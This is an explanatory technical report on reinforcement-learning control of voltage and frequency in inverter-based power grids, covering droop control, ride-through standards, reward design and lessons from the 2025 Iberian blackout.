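# Learned control of voltage and frequency in inverter-based power grids: safety and resistance to manipulation

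## Inverter control and reinforcement learning in brief

Learned control of inverter-based grids uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trial and reward, to decide how solar plants, wind farms and batteries support the grid's voltage and frequency. These plants are called inverter-based resources (IBRs) because they connect to the grid through inverters, power-electronic converters that produce alternating current. Their behaviour depends far more on software than on machinery. In most inverters, the software follows fixed rules with a few adjustable numbers. Researchers want to train agents to keep adjusting those numbers, because a grid with a lot of solar and wind changes faster than engineers can retune the inverters by hand. However, a bad adjustment directly affects the physical grid, whether the agent made a mistake or somebody fed it false measurements.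 The harm depends on which number the agent changed and how the other layers of control respond.

### Power, frequency and voltage

In an alternating-current network, voltage and current rise and fall as waves, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When the two waves are in step, power flows steadily from source to load. This is active power, P, and it does the useful work. When the current wave runs ahead of the voltage wave or lags behind it, some power also sloshes back and forth between source and load in every cycle and does no net work. This is reactive power, Q. For a voltage V, a current I and an angle φ between the two waves,

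P = V I cos φ and Q = V I sin φ.

An inverter can set the angle φ, within the current limit of its electronics. An inverter rated at 100 kVA that delivers 80 kW of active power can also provide up to 60 kvar of reactive power, since 80² + 60² = 100².

Frequency depends on the balance between supply and demand across the whole grid. The wires store almost no energy, so the grid needs a source for all the power customers draw at the moment they draw it. If power plants put in less than customers take out, the shortfall comes from the kinetic energy of the heavy rotors in conventional plants, and the rotors slow down. These synchronous generators all turn in step, so they slow down together and, apart from brief local swings, the frequency falls equally everywhere on the grid.

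*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary 60 Hz grid in which thirty 1,000 MW generators serve a 30,000 MW load. One generator fails. The other 29 still receive steam for 1,000 MW each while the load still draws 30,000 MW, so each rotor supplies an extra 34 MW from its stored energy. A rotor stores about 4 gigawatt-seconds and the whole fleet roughly 115, so the fleet loses a little under 1% of its energy in the first second. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the rotors slow by a little under half a percent and the frequency falls by about 0.26 Hz. In general, for a shortfall ΔP, a nominal frequency f₀ and a stored energy E, the frequency initially falls at a rate of f₀ ΔP / 2E. Without corrective action, the example grid would fall in about two seconds to 59.5 Hz, the level at which much of the United States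 starts to disconnect customers automatically.

Voltage has no such common value. Each line between a source and a customer has a resistance R and a reactance X (the opposition that its magnetic field puts up to alternating current), and a plant that injects P and Q at the end of the line raises the voltage there by approximately

ΔV ≈ (R P + X Q) / V.

Engineers usually do this calculation in per unit (pu), where each quantity is a fraction of its rated value. With X = 0.1 pu, injecting 0.3 pu of reactive power raises the voltage at the end of the line by about 0.03 pu, or 3%. The voltage in a town on another line barely changes. On high-voltage lines, X is much larger than R, so reactive power is the natural means of controlling voltage. In low-voltage neighbourhood cables, R matters as well, so the active power from rooftop panels raises the voltage by itself on a sunny afternoon.

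Whether or not its controller is learned, an inverter can detect a shortage of generation hundreds of kilometres away by measuring the frequency at its own terminals, but it cannot detect a low voltage at the far end of its own street that way.

### Grid-following and grid-forming inverters

A grid-following inverter measures the voltage waveform at its terminals and injects current in step with it. It tracks the waveform's phase with a phase-locked loop, a feedback loop that continually adjusts an internal clock to match the grid. *Fusion of Microgrid Control with Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (She, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid-following inverter as a current source that takes a power setpoint as its input, and a grid-forming inverter as a voltage source that takes a voltage reference and synchronises itself without a phase-locked loop. Because a grid-following inverter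 needs another source to follow, it cannot start a dead network.

The two respond differently in the first instants after a disturbance. The power that leaves a grid-forming inverter obeys the same law as the power of a spinning generator,

P = (E V / X) sin δ,

where E is the inverter's internal voltage, V the grid's, X the reactance between them and δ the angle by which the internal voltage leads. If a large load switches on nearby, the grid's voltage wave slips back, δ widens and more power flows at once, before any software has calculated anything. A grid-following inverter holds its current at first, and changes it only after its phase-locked loop and its other controls have registered the event. NREL's *Introduction to Grid Forming Inverters*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, accordingly defines grid-forming control by an internal voltage that stays constant or nearly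 so over these first instants. People often define it more loosely, by the services an inverter offers, and that causes confusion: droop response and the damping of oscillations can come from grid-following inverters too, as ESIG's *Testing the Performance of Grid-Forming Resources* points out (ESIG is the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers).

Grid-forming plants are still few. Hoke (2026), in *Grid Forming vs. Grid Following Batteries*, cited a tracker with 72 in operation worldwide, 51 of them batteries, and 24 more on the way. Buyers have lacked an agreed test of whether a product qualifies as grid-forming. The UNIFI Consortium's *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) set out the same requirements for every manufacturer. According to Hoke, this third version is the first with numerical pass-or-fail criteria.

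When inverters replace rotating machines, the grid loses inertia, the energy stored in the machines' rotors. Solar panels and batteries have no rotor, and a modern wind turbine's electronics separate its rotor from the grid's frequency. If inverters with no frequency response replaced ten of the 29 surviving generators in the example above, the stored energy would drop to 76 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency would fall at about 0.39 Hz per second, and the grace period would shrink from two seconds to about 1.3. Inverters also supply less current to a short circuit. A synchronous generator can supply several times its rated current, which protective relays use to detect the fault, but an inverter has to limit its current to avoid damaging its transistors.

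Denholm and colleagues do not treat the loss of inertia as a barrier, because inverters can respond many times faster than conventional plants. A conventional plant has to open a valve and wait for steam or water, and the grid needs inertia largely to cover that wait. A grid that uses inverters well therefore needs less inertia. The inverters still need a source of energy for this response. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) lists the conditions for solar plants, which include power held in reserve and a buffer on the direct-current side. A solar array that already delivers all the power it can has no reserve. Practice so far supports Denholm and colleagues' view, at least where operators have planned for it. Hoke reports that inverter-based resources make up 47% of installed capacity in the main Texas grid, and that the Hawaiian island of Kauai at times gets 90% of its power from inverters.

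### The layers of control

Several controllers, arranged in layers, operate an inverter. Each layer is slower than the one below it and gives it a target.

| Layer | Typical timescale | Acts on | Passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Microseconds | A voltage command | On-off pulses to the transistors |
| Current and voltage loops | Below a millisecond to tens of milliseconds | Measured current and voltage | The voltage command |
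| Droop control or volt-var curve | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Local power, frequency or voltage | Frequency and voltage references, or power setpoints |
| Secondary control | Seconds to minutes | Remaining deviations of frequency and voltage | Corrections to the references |
| Dispatch (tertiary control) | Minutes to hours | Forecasts, costs and a model of the network | Power setpoints for each plant |

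At the lowest level of an inverter's control, transistors switch on and off thousands or tens of thousands of times a second, and a filter smooths the pulses into a wave. One level up, a current loop compares the measured current with its target and corrects the voltage command. A voltage loop sets that target in a grid-forming inverter, and a power controller sets it in a grid-following one. These loops protect the hardware and must act within a fraction of a cycle, so manufacturers fix them at the factory.

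The next layer holds the rules that make separate inverters cooperate without talking to each other. For grid-forming inverters the usual rule is droop control:

f = f_ref − m P

V = V_ref − n Q

Here f and V are the frequency and voltage that the inverter produces, P and Q are the active and reactive power that it measures at its output, f_ref and V_ref are the references at zero power, and m and n are the droop slopes. Pairing P with f and Q with V suits networks that are mostly inductive. She et al. note that microgrids with resistive lines use the reverse pairing.

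The rule works by negative feedback. *Model Specification of Droop-Controlled, Grid-Forming Inverters (REGFM_A1)* (Du, Lasseter and colleagues, 2023) describes two inverters side by side, one of which suddenly delivers more power. The droop rule lowers that inverter's frequency, so its voltage wave slips back relative to its neighbour's, which reduces the angle δ and therefore its power. The two inverters settle at the same frequency with a stable division of the load. The model's example settings are a frequency droop of 1%, within a normal range of 0.5 to 5%, and a voltage droop of 5%. Filters smooth the power measurements over 0.01 to 0.1 seconds, and that delay limits how fast this layer can respond.

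A small case makes the arithmetic plain. Take a microgrid (a local network that can run on its own) with a nominal frequency of 60 Hz and two grid-forming inverters rated at 100 kW each. A droop of 1% means that the frequency falls by 1% of 60 Hz, or 0.6 Hz, between no load and full load, so m = 0.006 Hz per kilowatt. Both references stand at 60 Hz and the load is 100 kW. In steady state both inverters run at the same frequency, and with equal references and equal slopes this forces P to be equal too: 50 kW each. The frequency settles at

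60 − 0.006 × 50 = 59.7 Hz.

This microgrid has no rotating generators, so its frequency carries information about the load only because the droop rule makes frequency depend on load. A learning algorithm allowed to rewrite that rule could change or remove this relationship.

The 0.3 Hz deviation results from sharing load without communication, and secondary control removes it. The secondary controller measures 59.7 Hz and raises both references by 0.3 Hz, to 60.3 Hz. Each inverter still carries 50 kW, so the frequency becomes 60.3 − 0.3 = 60 Hz. If the correction reached only one inverter, the frequency would rise halfway, to 59.85 Hz, and that inverter would carry 75 kW while the other carried 25 kW. A wrong reference can therefore overload an inverter even when the frequency moves closer to 60 Hz.

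Designers often write the same rule with a power setpoint, P_set. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, in which the frequency equals its nominal value minus m (P − P_set), so f_ref = f_nominal + m P_set. In the example, raising f_ref by 0.3 Hz is equivalent to raising each inverter's power setpoint by 50 kW. Some inverters, called virtual synchronous generators, also imitate a rotor. They respond to how fast the frequency is changing as well as how far it has moved, which gives the microgrid a software version of inertia.

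Voltage droop follows the same pattern, but the inverters share reactive power only roughly because voltage, unlike frequency, differs from one inverter to the next. The droop still keeps two neighbouring inverters with slightly different voltage references from circulating reactive power between them, which would needlessly use up their current capacity.

Most rooftop and many larger solar inverters follow the grid. Their counterpart to voltage droop is the volt-var curve, a stored curve that maps measured voltage to reactive power. For example, a curve might have the inverter supply reactive power equal to 44% of its rating at 0.92 pu and below, taper to zero at 0.98 pu, stay at zero up to 1.02 pu, and then absorb increasing amounts, up to 44% at 1.08 pu. At 1.05 pu, halfway down the last slope, the inverter absorbs 22%. A companion volt-watt curve cuts active power when the voltage climbs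 too high. Under the US interconnection standard IEEE 1547, both curves consist of straight segments that never rise with voltage. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies for Distributed Energy Resource* (Arnold, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes them with five adjustable voltages. Because the curves are stored as data, an operator can change them remotely. The same paper reports that in Hawaii, utilities and a manufacturer once updated 800,000 inverters in a single day.

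She and colleagues sort secondary control designs by how they communicate measurements and corrections. A central controller shares power accurately, but if it fails, the whole scheme stops working. In a distributed design, each inverter exchanges data with its neighbours, which removes the single point of failure, but the inverters take longer to agree as the network grows. A decentralised design uses only local measurements, so it has no communication delay, but it shares power less accurately and allows larger deviations. Dispatch sits above secondary control and sets each plant's power target every few minutes or hours by solving an optimisation problem over forecasts and costs.

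### Reinforcement learning

An agent in reinforcement learning is a controller that repeats a simple cycle. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the reward together with the next observation. The function that turns observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights so that the policy collects as much reward as possible over time, or formally so that it maximises the expected value of

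r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the two-inverter microgrid, an agent could replace the secondary controller. Its observation is the frequency, its action is a change to both references, and its reward after each step is −(f − 60)², the negative square of the deviation. Starting at 59.7 Hz, a policy that adds 0.1 Hz per step passes through 59.8 and 59.9 Hz and receives rewards of −0.04, −0.01, and then 0. A policy that adds 0.3 Hz at once receives 0 from the first step, while one that adds 0.6 Hz overshoots to 60.3 Hz and receives −0.09. The agent tries variations without being told which is right, and training shifts its weights towards those that received higher rewards. The reward alone defines the agent's objective. This one has no term for an overloaded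 inverter, so training does not teach the agent to avoid overloads.

Many algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine which way to adjust the actor. She et al. recommend such methods for continuous quantities like power references. For discrete choices, such as the position of a transformer tap, they recommend simpler methods that learn only the value of each action.

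The trial and error happens in simulation because actions early in training are close to random, and no operator would allow them on a live network. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator that began each episode with a randomly chosen disturbance (false setpoints), accepted an action at each step and returned the resulting voltages and reward. They then moved the finished policies to a more detailed real-time simulator to check that the behaviour carried over. Training uses many short runs. Arnold and colleagues simulated 700 seconds per run on a small 37-node feeder, in one-second steps. They reported that a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, had needed several hours of training on networks of that size and tens of hours on one with 8,500 nodes.

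A policy that works well in its simulator may work poorly where conditions differ. The jump of 0.3 Hz in one step is perfect in a model with no measurement delay but may be a poor choice in one with delay. She and colleagues advise against using a policy where conditions differ much from those in training, and note that most studies train and test on a network whose layout never changes. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* that real grids drift away from their models. They note that operators' own simulations sometimes fail to reproduce oscillations that have occurred on the grid, partly because manufacturers keep inverter controls secret.

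Large networks have many inverters with different owners and patchy communication, so researchers often give each inverter or microgrid its own agent. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents that work well alone can fail when they run together. Suppose each inverter in the example has an agent that was trained alone, while the other inverter's reference stayed fixed. Moving one reference shifts the frequency by half as much, so each agent learns to change its reference by twice the deviation it measures. If both agents then run together at 59.7 Hz, each adds 0.6 Hz, and the microgrid jumps to 60.3 Hz. Each then subtracts 0.6 Hz, the frequency drops back to 59.7 Hz, and the oscillation continues indefinitely. Training the agents together exposes the problem, but it remains hard to solve because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the other learns.

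The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator where every quantity is available, so the critic can receive the observations and actions of all agents. It can then attribute the overshoot to the two corrections combined, and each actor learns to make a smaller correction. The actors receive only local observations, even during training. Engineers can therefore discard the critic afterwards and install each actor at its own inverter without a communication link.

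Arnold and colleagues used a looser version of the idea, without a central critic. They trained one policy on the worst voltage oscillation and the worst imbalance between phases anywhere on the feeder, then gave each inverter a copy that used readings from the nearest three-phase node instead. This training is simple and takes little computation, but the deployed policy works from a different kind of observation than the one it learned on. An inverter in a stable part of the feeder may not detect oscillation or imbalance at the other end.

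## The limits a voltage or frequency controller must respect

The reward in the two-inverter example left out overloads. A reward for a real grid has to account for many more limits, some from the hardware and others from rules about when a plant may disconnect.

### Normal ranges and hardware limits

North American utilities aim to keep the voltage on distribution feeders between 0.95 and 1.05 pu. Voltage above that band ages insulation faster and can overheat transformers, while voltage below it makes motors draw more current to do the same work. Most of Europe applies the same 5% margin to its 400 kV transmission lines, a range of 380 to 420 kV.

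Frequency normally stays within a small fraction of a hertz of its nominal value, and the limits that worry operators are emergency ones. For continental Europe, ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II First Report* (2023) examined whether a grid that had split into parts would black out because its frequency left the range of 47.5 to 51.5 Hz or initially moved faster than 1 Hz per second. (ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission system operators.)

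The inverter's own limit is its current. Apparent power is voltage times current, so for a maximum current I_max the inverter must satisfy

P² + Q² ≤ (V I_max)².

At rated voltage, the 100 kVA inverter described earlier can deliver 80 kW and 60 kvar together. At 0.9 pu, the same current provides only 90 kVA, so an inverter delivering 80 kW can supply only √(90² − 80²), or about 41 kvar. At 0.5 pu, it cannot deliver 80 kW at all. The inverter's capacity to support a low voltage shrinks as the voltage falls, and a controller that learned its limits at rated voltage will command more power than the inverter can deliver.

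### Why a protective trip can spread

Protection relays disconnect, or trip, a plant when voltage or frequency stays outside a set range for a set time. Owners want this because a new inverter costs more than a few minutes of lost output. But the plant also helps hold the grid's voltage and frequency steady, and tripping it removes that support.

Suppose a plant absorbs enough reactive power to lower the local voltage by 3%. If the voltage climbs anyway and the plant trips, the voltage immediately rises by that 3%, leaving it higher at neighbouring plants than the level that tripped the first plant. Those with similar settings trip too. Trips spread the same way at low frequency, because each plant that disconnects to protect itself worsens the power shortage that lowered the frequency.

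An inverter can also fail to support the grid while staying connected. In momentary cessation, it temporarily stops injecting current. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) cites twelve reports on how inverter-based plants behaved in disturbances, and states that the industry had known of the problem since at least 2016. Many of the plants had never been programmed to support the grid.

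### PRC-029-1 and the IEEE standards

Regulators responded by requiring plants to ride through disturbances, which means staying connected and continuing to operate. In North America, the main rule for large inverter-based plants is PRC-029-1, *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote it as one of its mandatory reliability standards, which FERC must approve in the United States.

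PRC-029-1 applies to the owners of inverter-based plants on the bulk electric system, and of smaller inverter-based plants that add up to at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or more. It does not cover rooftop panels or most plants on distribution feeders. For each voltage at the plant's main transformer, the standard sets a minimum time before the plant may trip.

| Voltage (pu) | Solar, batteries and most other plants | Wind plants with an AC connection |
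|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | May trip | May trip |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | No time limit | No time limit |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 0.25 | 0.32 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

The plant must stay connected indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds down to 57.0 or up to 61.8 Hz, as long as the frequency changes no faster than 5 Hz per second. The lower limits are deliberately set well below 59.5 Hz, where much of the United States starts to disconnect customers, because shedding load helps only if the generators stay connected.

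Besides staying connected, the inverter must use its current to support the voltage during a deep dip, with reactive power first unless the grid operator asks otherwise. Below 0.10 pu it may stop injecting current, but it must start again within five cycles of the voltage returning to a higher band. Active power must return to its pre-dip level within one second of the voltage returning to normal, and the plant must not push the voltage above the upper limits during recovery. Owners may not set a relay to trip on a voltage reading that covers less than one cycle, because a brief spike could then disconnect the plant.

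A plant may still disconnect if it must do so to clear a fault, or if switching elsewhere on the grid makes the voltage's phase angle jump by more than 25 degrees. Older plants can get an exemption if only new hardware would fix the problem. If a software update or a change of settings would be enough, the owner must make it.

Within the normal range, PRC-029-1 lets the plant's controller settings determine reactive power. A learned controller could choose those settings, but the owner remains responsible for the plant's behaviour.

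FERC approved the standard in July 2025 in Order No. 909 and gave NERC twelve months from the order's effective date to address three complaints. Owners wanted to know what evidence would support an exemption. Some plants that connect through high-voltage direct-current links risked overheating if they met the full requirements. Developers had also already designed projects that would start operating only after the deadline. FERC ordered NERC to clarify the evidence needed for an exemption and let it decide whether the other two complaints required changes.

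Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, lists 1 October 2026 as the enforcement date for PRC-029-1. A revision, PRC-029-2, passed an industry ballot in July 2026. New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) reports 88.12% approval and lists the council's own vote against, while Texas RE reports 90.75% approval. NERC's board was due to consider the revision on 18 August, before the 28 August deadline for filing it with FERC. The revision cannot replace the first version in the United States without FERC's approval. Meanwhile, NERC has posted a guide on enforcement discretion for PRC-029-1, which is linked in *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901* (2026) from ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid.

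Two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set similar requirements. IEEE 2800 applies to inverter-based plants on the transmission network and is voluntary in itself. According to FERC, NERC borrowed its terminology for the zones in which a plant must stay connected, and dropped a plan for stricter criteria after the industry objected. IEEE 1547 applies to plants on distribution feeders and becomes binding when a state regulator or a utility writes it into its connection rules. It must also prevent rooftop inverters from keeping a feeder live after it loses its supply, which could endanger a repair crew. This danger rarely arises on the transmission network. Inverters on a feeder must therefore disconnect promptly when the supply is lost, and this requirement competes with the requirement to ride through disturbances.

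### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first driven by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts traced it to a combination of technical and operational failures; learned control was not the cause. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's separate investigation ruled out a cyberattack.

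Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power. If a plant absorbs k units of reactive power for each unit of active power, then Q = −kP, and the earlier formula for the voltage at the end of a line becomes

ΔV ≈ (R − kX) P / V.

On a 400 kV line, X is roughly ten times R, so the bracket is negative for any k above about 0.1. Running the plant then lowers the voltage, and cutting its output raises it. With R = 0.01, X = 0.1 and k = 0.2, a plant at 1 pu of output lowers the voltage by 1%, and halving its output raises the voltage by 0.5%. This rule does not respond to voltage. Under a volt-var curve, the plant would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. The plants were capable of this. Spain had required the capability for many years without using it, according to the US Electric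 Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025). UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the system operator was still waiting for regulators to approve a rule change.

The last half hour before the blackout began with two oscillations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes the first as a 0.63 Hz swing from 12:03 to 12:08, which the panel traced to power converters in the south of Spain. The second was a 0.2 Hz swing from 12:19 to 12:22, in which large parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators damped both, partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it consumes, so the voltage rose.

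Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had switched some off when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

The voltage began to rise quickly around that time. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and, because their power factor was fixed, absorbed less reactive power. Rooftop systems tripped on high voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz at 12:33:16, then 928 MW across several provinces in the next two seconds. These trips removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds, and each one reduced the reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants. The peninsula's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current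 lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and the last link was lost three seconds later.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, which left very little margin because generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some had relays set to trip at lower voltages, and some tripped without delay. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last wave of trips disconnected. Several conventional power stations had also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, denied wrongdoing. The panel was not asked to assign blame.

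Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It was meant for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is already too high. UKERC quotes the panel as saying that more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism either.

Stricter ride-through rules might have slowed the cascade, but they only require plants to stay connected for a limited time. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a passage of the final report according to which the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. PRC-029-1 would have required plants to stay connected at that voltage for one second. Ride-through gives voltage control time to work, but Spain had too little working voltage control.

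The panel therefore recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed power factor. It also recommends that operators automate the shunt reactors and be able to see in real time how much reactive power they have left, and that Spain keep to the 380 to 420 kV range. The panel wants tighter limits on how fast plants change their active power because it found that some setpoint changes moved the voltage about as abruptly as switching equipment in or out.

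### Odessa, Texas, 2022

In June 2022, a fault near Odessa in western Texas led solar plants over a wide area to trip or cut their output, and together they lost well over 1,000 MW, although they did not have to disconnect for the fault to be cleared. The plants had different owners, but their controls and protection responded to the brief disturbance in similar ways.

The blog article *The Other Two Legs of the Stool*, by kilovar1959, reports that owners of several solar plants stopped them from tripping on high voltage by reducing a setting called the K-factor from 2 to 1. The K-factor determines how much reactive current an inverter adds for a given fall in voltage. At a K-factor of 2, a dip of 0.3 pu calls for 0.6 pu of extra current. If the inverter still injects that current when the fault clears, it can push the voltage above its own trip threshold. Halving the K-factor kept the plants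 online but also halved their support during the dip, and NERC rejected it as a fix. A learning agent rewarded only for the hours a plant stayed connected would have an incentive to make the same change.

### What the limits demand of a controller

A controller's outputs need bounds that change with conditions. If an agent sets the 100 kVA inverter to 80 kW and 80 kvar, the total is 113 kVA, so either active or reactive power must be reduced. The designer should decide in advance which one. The rate of change also needs a bound, given what fast setpoint changes did in Spain. But bounds alone prove little about safety, because a plant at a fixed power factor can stay within its rating and still make the voltage worse.

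The controller also has to be stable together with its neighbours. Suppose N identical inverters share a connection point, each changes the voltage there by X per unit of reactive power, and at every step each one sets its reactive power to −k times the last measured deviation e. If d is the deviation that would exist without them, then

e(next) = d − N k X e(now).

The voltage settles only if N k X is below 1. With kX = 0.3, the voltage settles after a series of shrinking swings if there are three inverters, but with four the swings grow until the inverters hit their limits. Real inverters filter their measurements and adjust their output more gradually, which allows a steeper response, but a test on a single inverter still cannot show that the group is stable.

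Communication will sometimes fail, and even when it works, a fast event may be over before a message can help. The last link to France was lost 27 seconds after the Granada trip. The first response therefore has to work from local measurements, and any remote correction should do little harm if it freezes at its last value. With droop control, for example, if the two-inverter microgrid loses its link while both references are at 60.3 Hz and the load then drops to zero, the frequency settles at 60.3 Hz, which is tolerable. An agent that replaced the droop rule and depended on the link would leave the microgrid with no local control to fall back on.

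The last requirement is that plants across the fleet should not all fail together. Take 1,000 plants of 10 MW, each with a 1% chance of responding wrongly to a given disturbance. If the errors are independent, the expected loss is 100 MW, and the actual loss will rarely exceed 200 MW. If all the plants run the same policy and share one flaw, the expected loss is still 100 MW, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 10,000 MW at once. No grid keeps that much power in reserve. Plants can come to share a flaw through copies of one policy, a common training set or a single remote update. The update of 800,000 Hawaiian inverters in one day suggests how many devices a single mistake could affect. An average score over many simulated disturbances will not reveal this risk, because the average loss is the same whether or not the errors are independent.

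## What learned agents measure and set

The designer of a learned voltage or frequency controller chooses what each agent measures, what it sets, how often it acts and what reward it receives. These choices largely determine how much harm a bad action can do, regardless of the learning algorithm.

### The control task as a game

Researchers treat the task as a game because the best action for one inverter depends on what the others do. At any moment the grid has a state s, which covers every voltage, current, load and battery charge. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, usually a small part of s, and its policy turns that into an action aᵢ. The actions of all N agents, together with chance events such as passing clouds, determine the next state, and each agent receives a reward rᵢ. In the cooperative version, which suits inverters that serve one grid, training looks for policies that maximise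 the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N),

where t counts the steps and the rewards are those received at step t.

Partial observation makes it hard for an agent to choose the right response. An inverter can measure 0.97 pu at its own terminals whether the end of the feeder is at 0.96 pu or 0.93 pu, but only the second case needs urgent support. No policy that uses this reading alone can respond correctly to both. Designers can give the agent memory, so that it can infer more from its recent readings, or let it receive messages from its neighbours. Otherwise they have to accept a single response that is a compromise between the two cases.

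*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Active Voltage Control benchmark, in which each agent is one solar inverter that sets its own reactive power. The smallest scenario has 6 agents, and the largest has 38 agents and 337 loads on a network of 322 buses (points where lines, loads or plants connect).

The reward has to combine several aims in one number. Fan, Lee and Wang (2021), in *PowerGym*, published an open-source training environment with four standard test networks, from 13 buses to 8,500 nodes. Its agent acts once an hour on capacitors, transformer taps and batteries, and its reward at each step is

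r = −(voltage violation + control effort + power loss).

The first term adds up how far each bus voltage lies outside 0.95 to 1.05 pu. The second penalizes the agent for switching capacitors, moving taps and discharging batteries, all of which wear out the equipment. The third is a weight times the fraction of power lost in the network.

On the 13-bus network, the weight on losses is 10. Cutting losses from 3% to 2% of total power therefore adds 0.1 to the reward, as much as removing a violation of 0.02 pu at each of five buses. An agent trained on this reward will leave some customers with low voltage if that saves enough energy, and the designer determines how much is enough when choosing the weights.

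Rewards for frequency control follow the same pattern. In *Quantum-Embedded Dynamic Security Control using Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Masoumi and Korkali (2025) penalised the squared frequency deviation, the squared rate of change of frequency, the spread between generators' rotor angles, and abrupt changes in the agent's actions.

### How each signal can go wrong

Buxin She and colleagues sort learned controllers by where their output enters the inverter's control chain. An agent that acts further down the chain has fewer layers below it to limit its mistakes.

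| Signal the agent sets | When an error takes effect | What can still contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching or terminal-voltage commands | Microseconds to milliseconds | The inverter's hardware protection |
| Current references | Milliseconds | The current limiter, then hardware protection |
| Active- and reactive-power setpoints | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | The current limit and the voltage response of other inverters |
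| Secondary voltage or frequency references | Tenths of a second | Droop control and the voltage and current loops |
| Droop and virtual-inertia coefficients | At the next disturbance, then as fast as droop acts | The current limit and checks on the permitted range |
| Volt-var curve parameters | When the voltage reaches the altered part of the curve, then within seconds | The current limit, checks on the curve and other inverters' curves |

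Containment is often weaker than it sounds. A current limiter restricts the magnitude of the current but not its phase, so an agent that sets current references can still make an inverter absorb reactive power at full current during a voltage dip. The limiter still protects the inverter's transistors, but absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby even further.

A reactive-power setpoint stays fixed until the agent acts again, so if it replaces the volt-var curve, the inverter stops responding to voltage between the agent's actions. This matters little if the agent acts 20 times a second, but a great deal if it acts every five minutes. A designer can avoid the problem by adding the agent's setpoint to the curve's output, so that the inverter still responds to voltage.

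Errors in coefficients can stay hidden. The two 100 kW inverters from earlier each have a power setpoint of 50 kW and a droop of 1%. Suppose an agent lowers the first inverter's droop to 0.5%, which is still within the normal range. Nothing changes while the load stays at 100 kW. When the load rises to 190 kW, the first inverter takes twice as much of the increase as the second, so it delivers 110 kW, which exceeds its rating, and the second delivers 80 kW. With equal droops, each would have delivered 95 kW and the frequency would have settled at 59.73 Hz. It settles at 59.82 Hz instead, which is closer to nominal, so an operator who monitored only the frequency would conclude that the agent's change had helped.

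The same applies to volt-var curves. In the earlier example curve, the inverter's absorption rises from zero to 44% of its rating between 1.02 and 1.08 pu, a slope of about 7.3. If an agent squeezes that rise into 0.02 pu, the slope becomes 22. With X = 0.1 pu, the product kX from the earlier stability example increases from 0.73 to 2.2, above the limit of 1, and the voltage starts to swing as soon as it enters that part of the curve. IEEE 1547's rule that the curve must never rise with voltage still allows this steeper curve, because the inverter's reactive power output still falls as voltage rises.

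Agents that set virtual inertia also have to act in time. Masoumi and Korkali trained one to adjust the inertia and power references of virtual synchronous generators after a short circuit, on a 39-bus test system where inverters supplied half the generation. They note that an ordinary agent reacts only to instability it can already measure, and that by then the generators' angles may have separated beyond recovery. They therefore added a neural network that predicts instability. (They also replaced the agent's own networks with simulated quantum circuits, which performed slightly worse than the ordinary version.)

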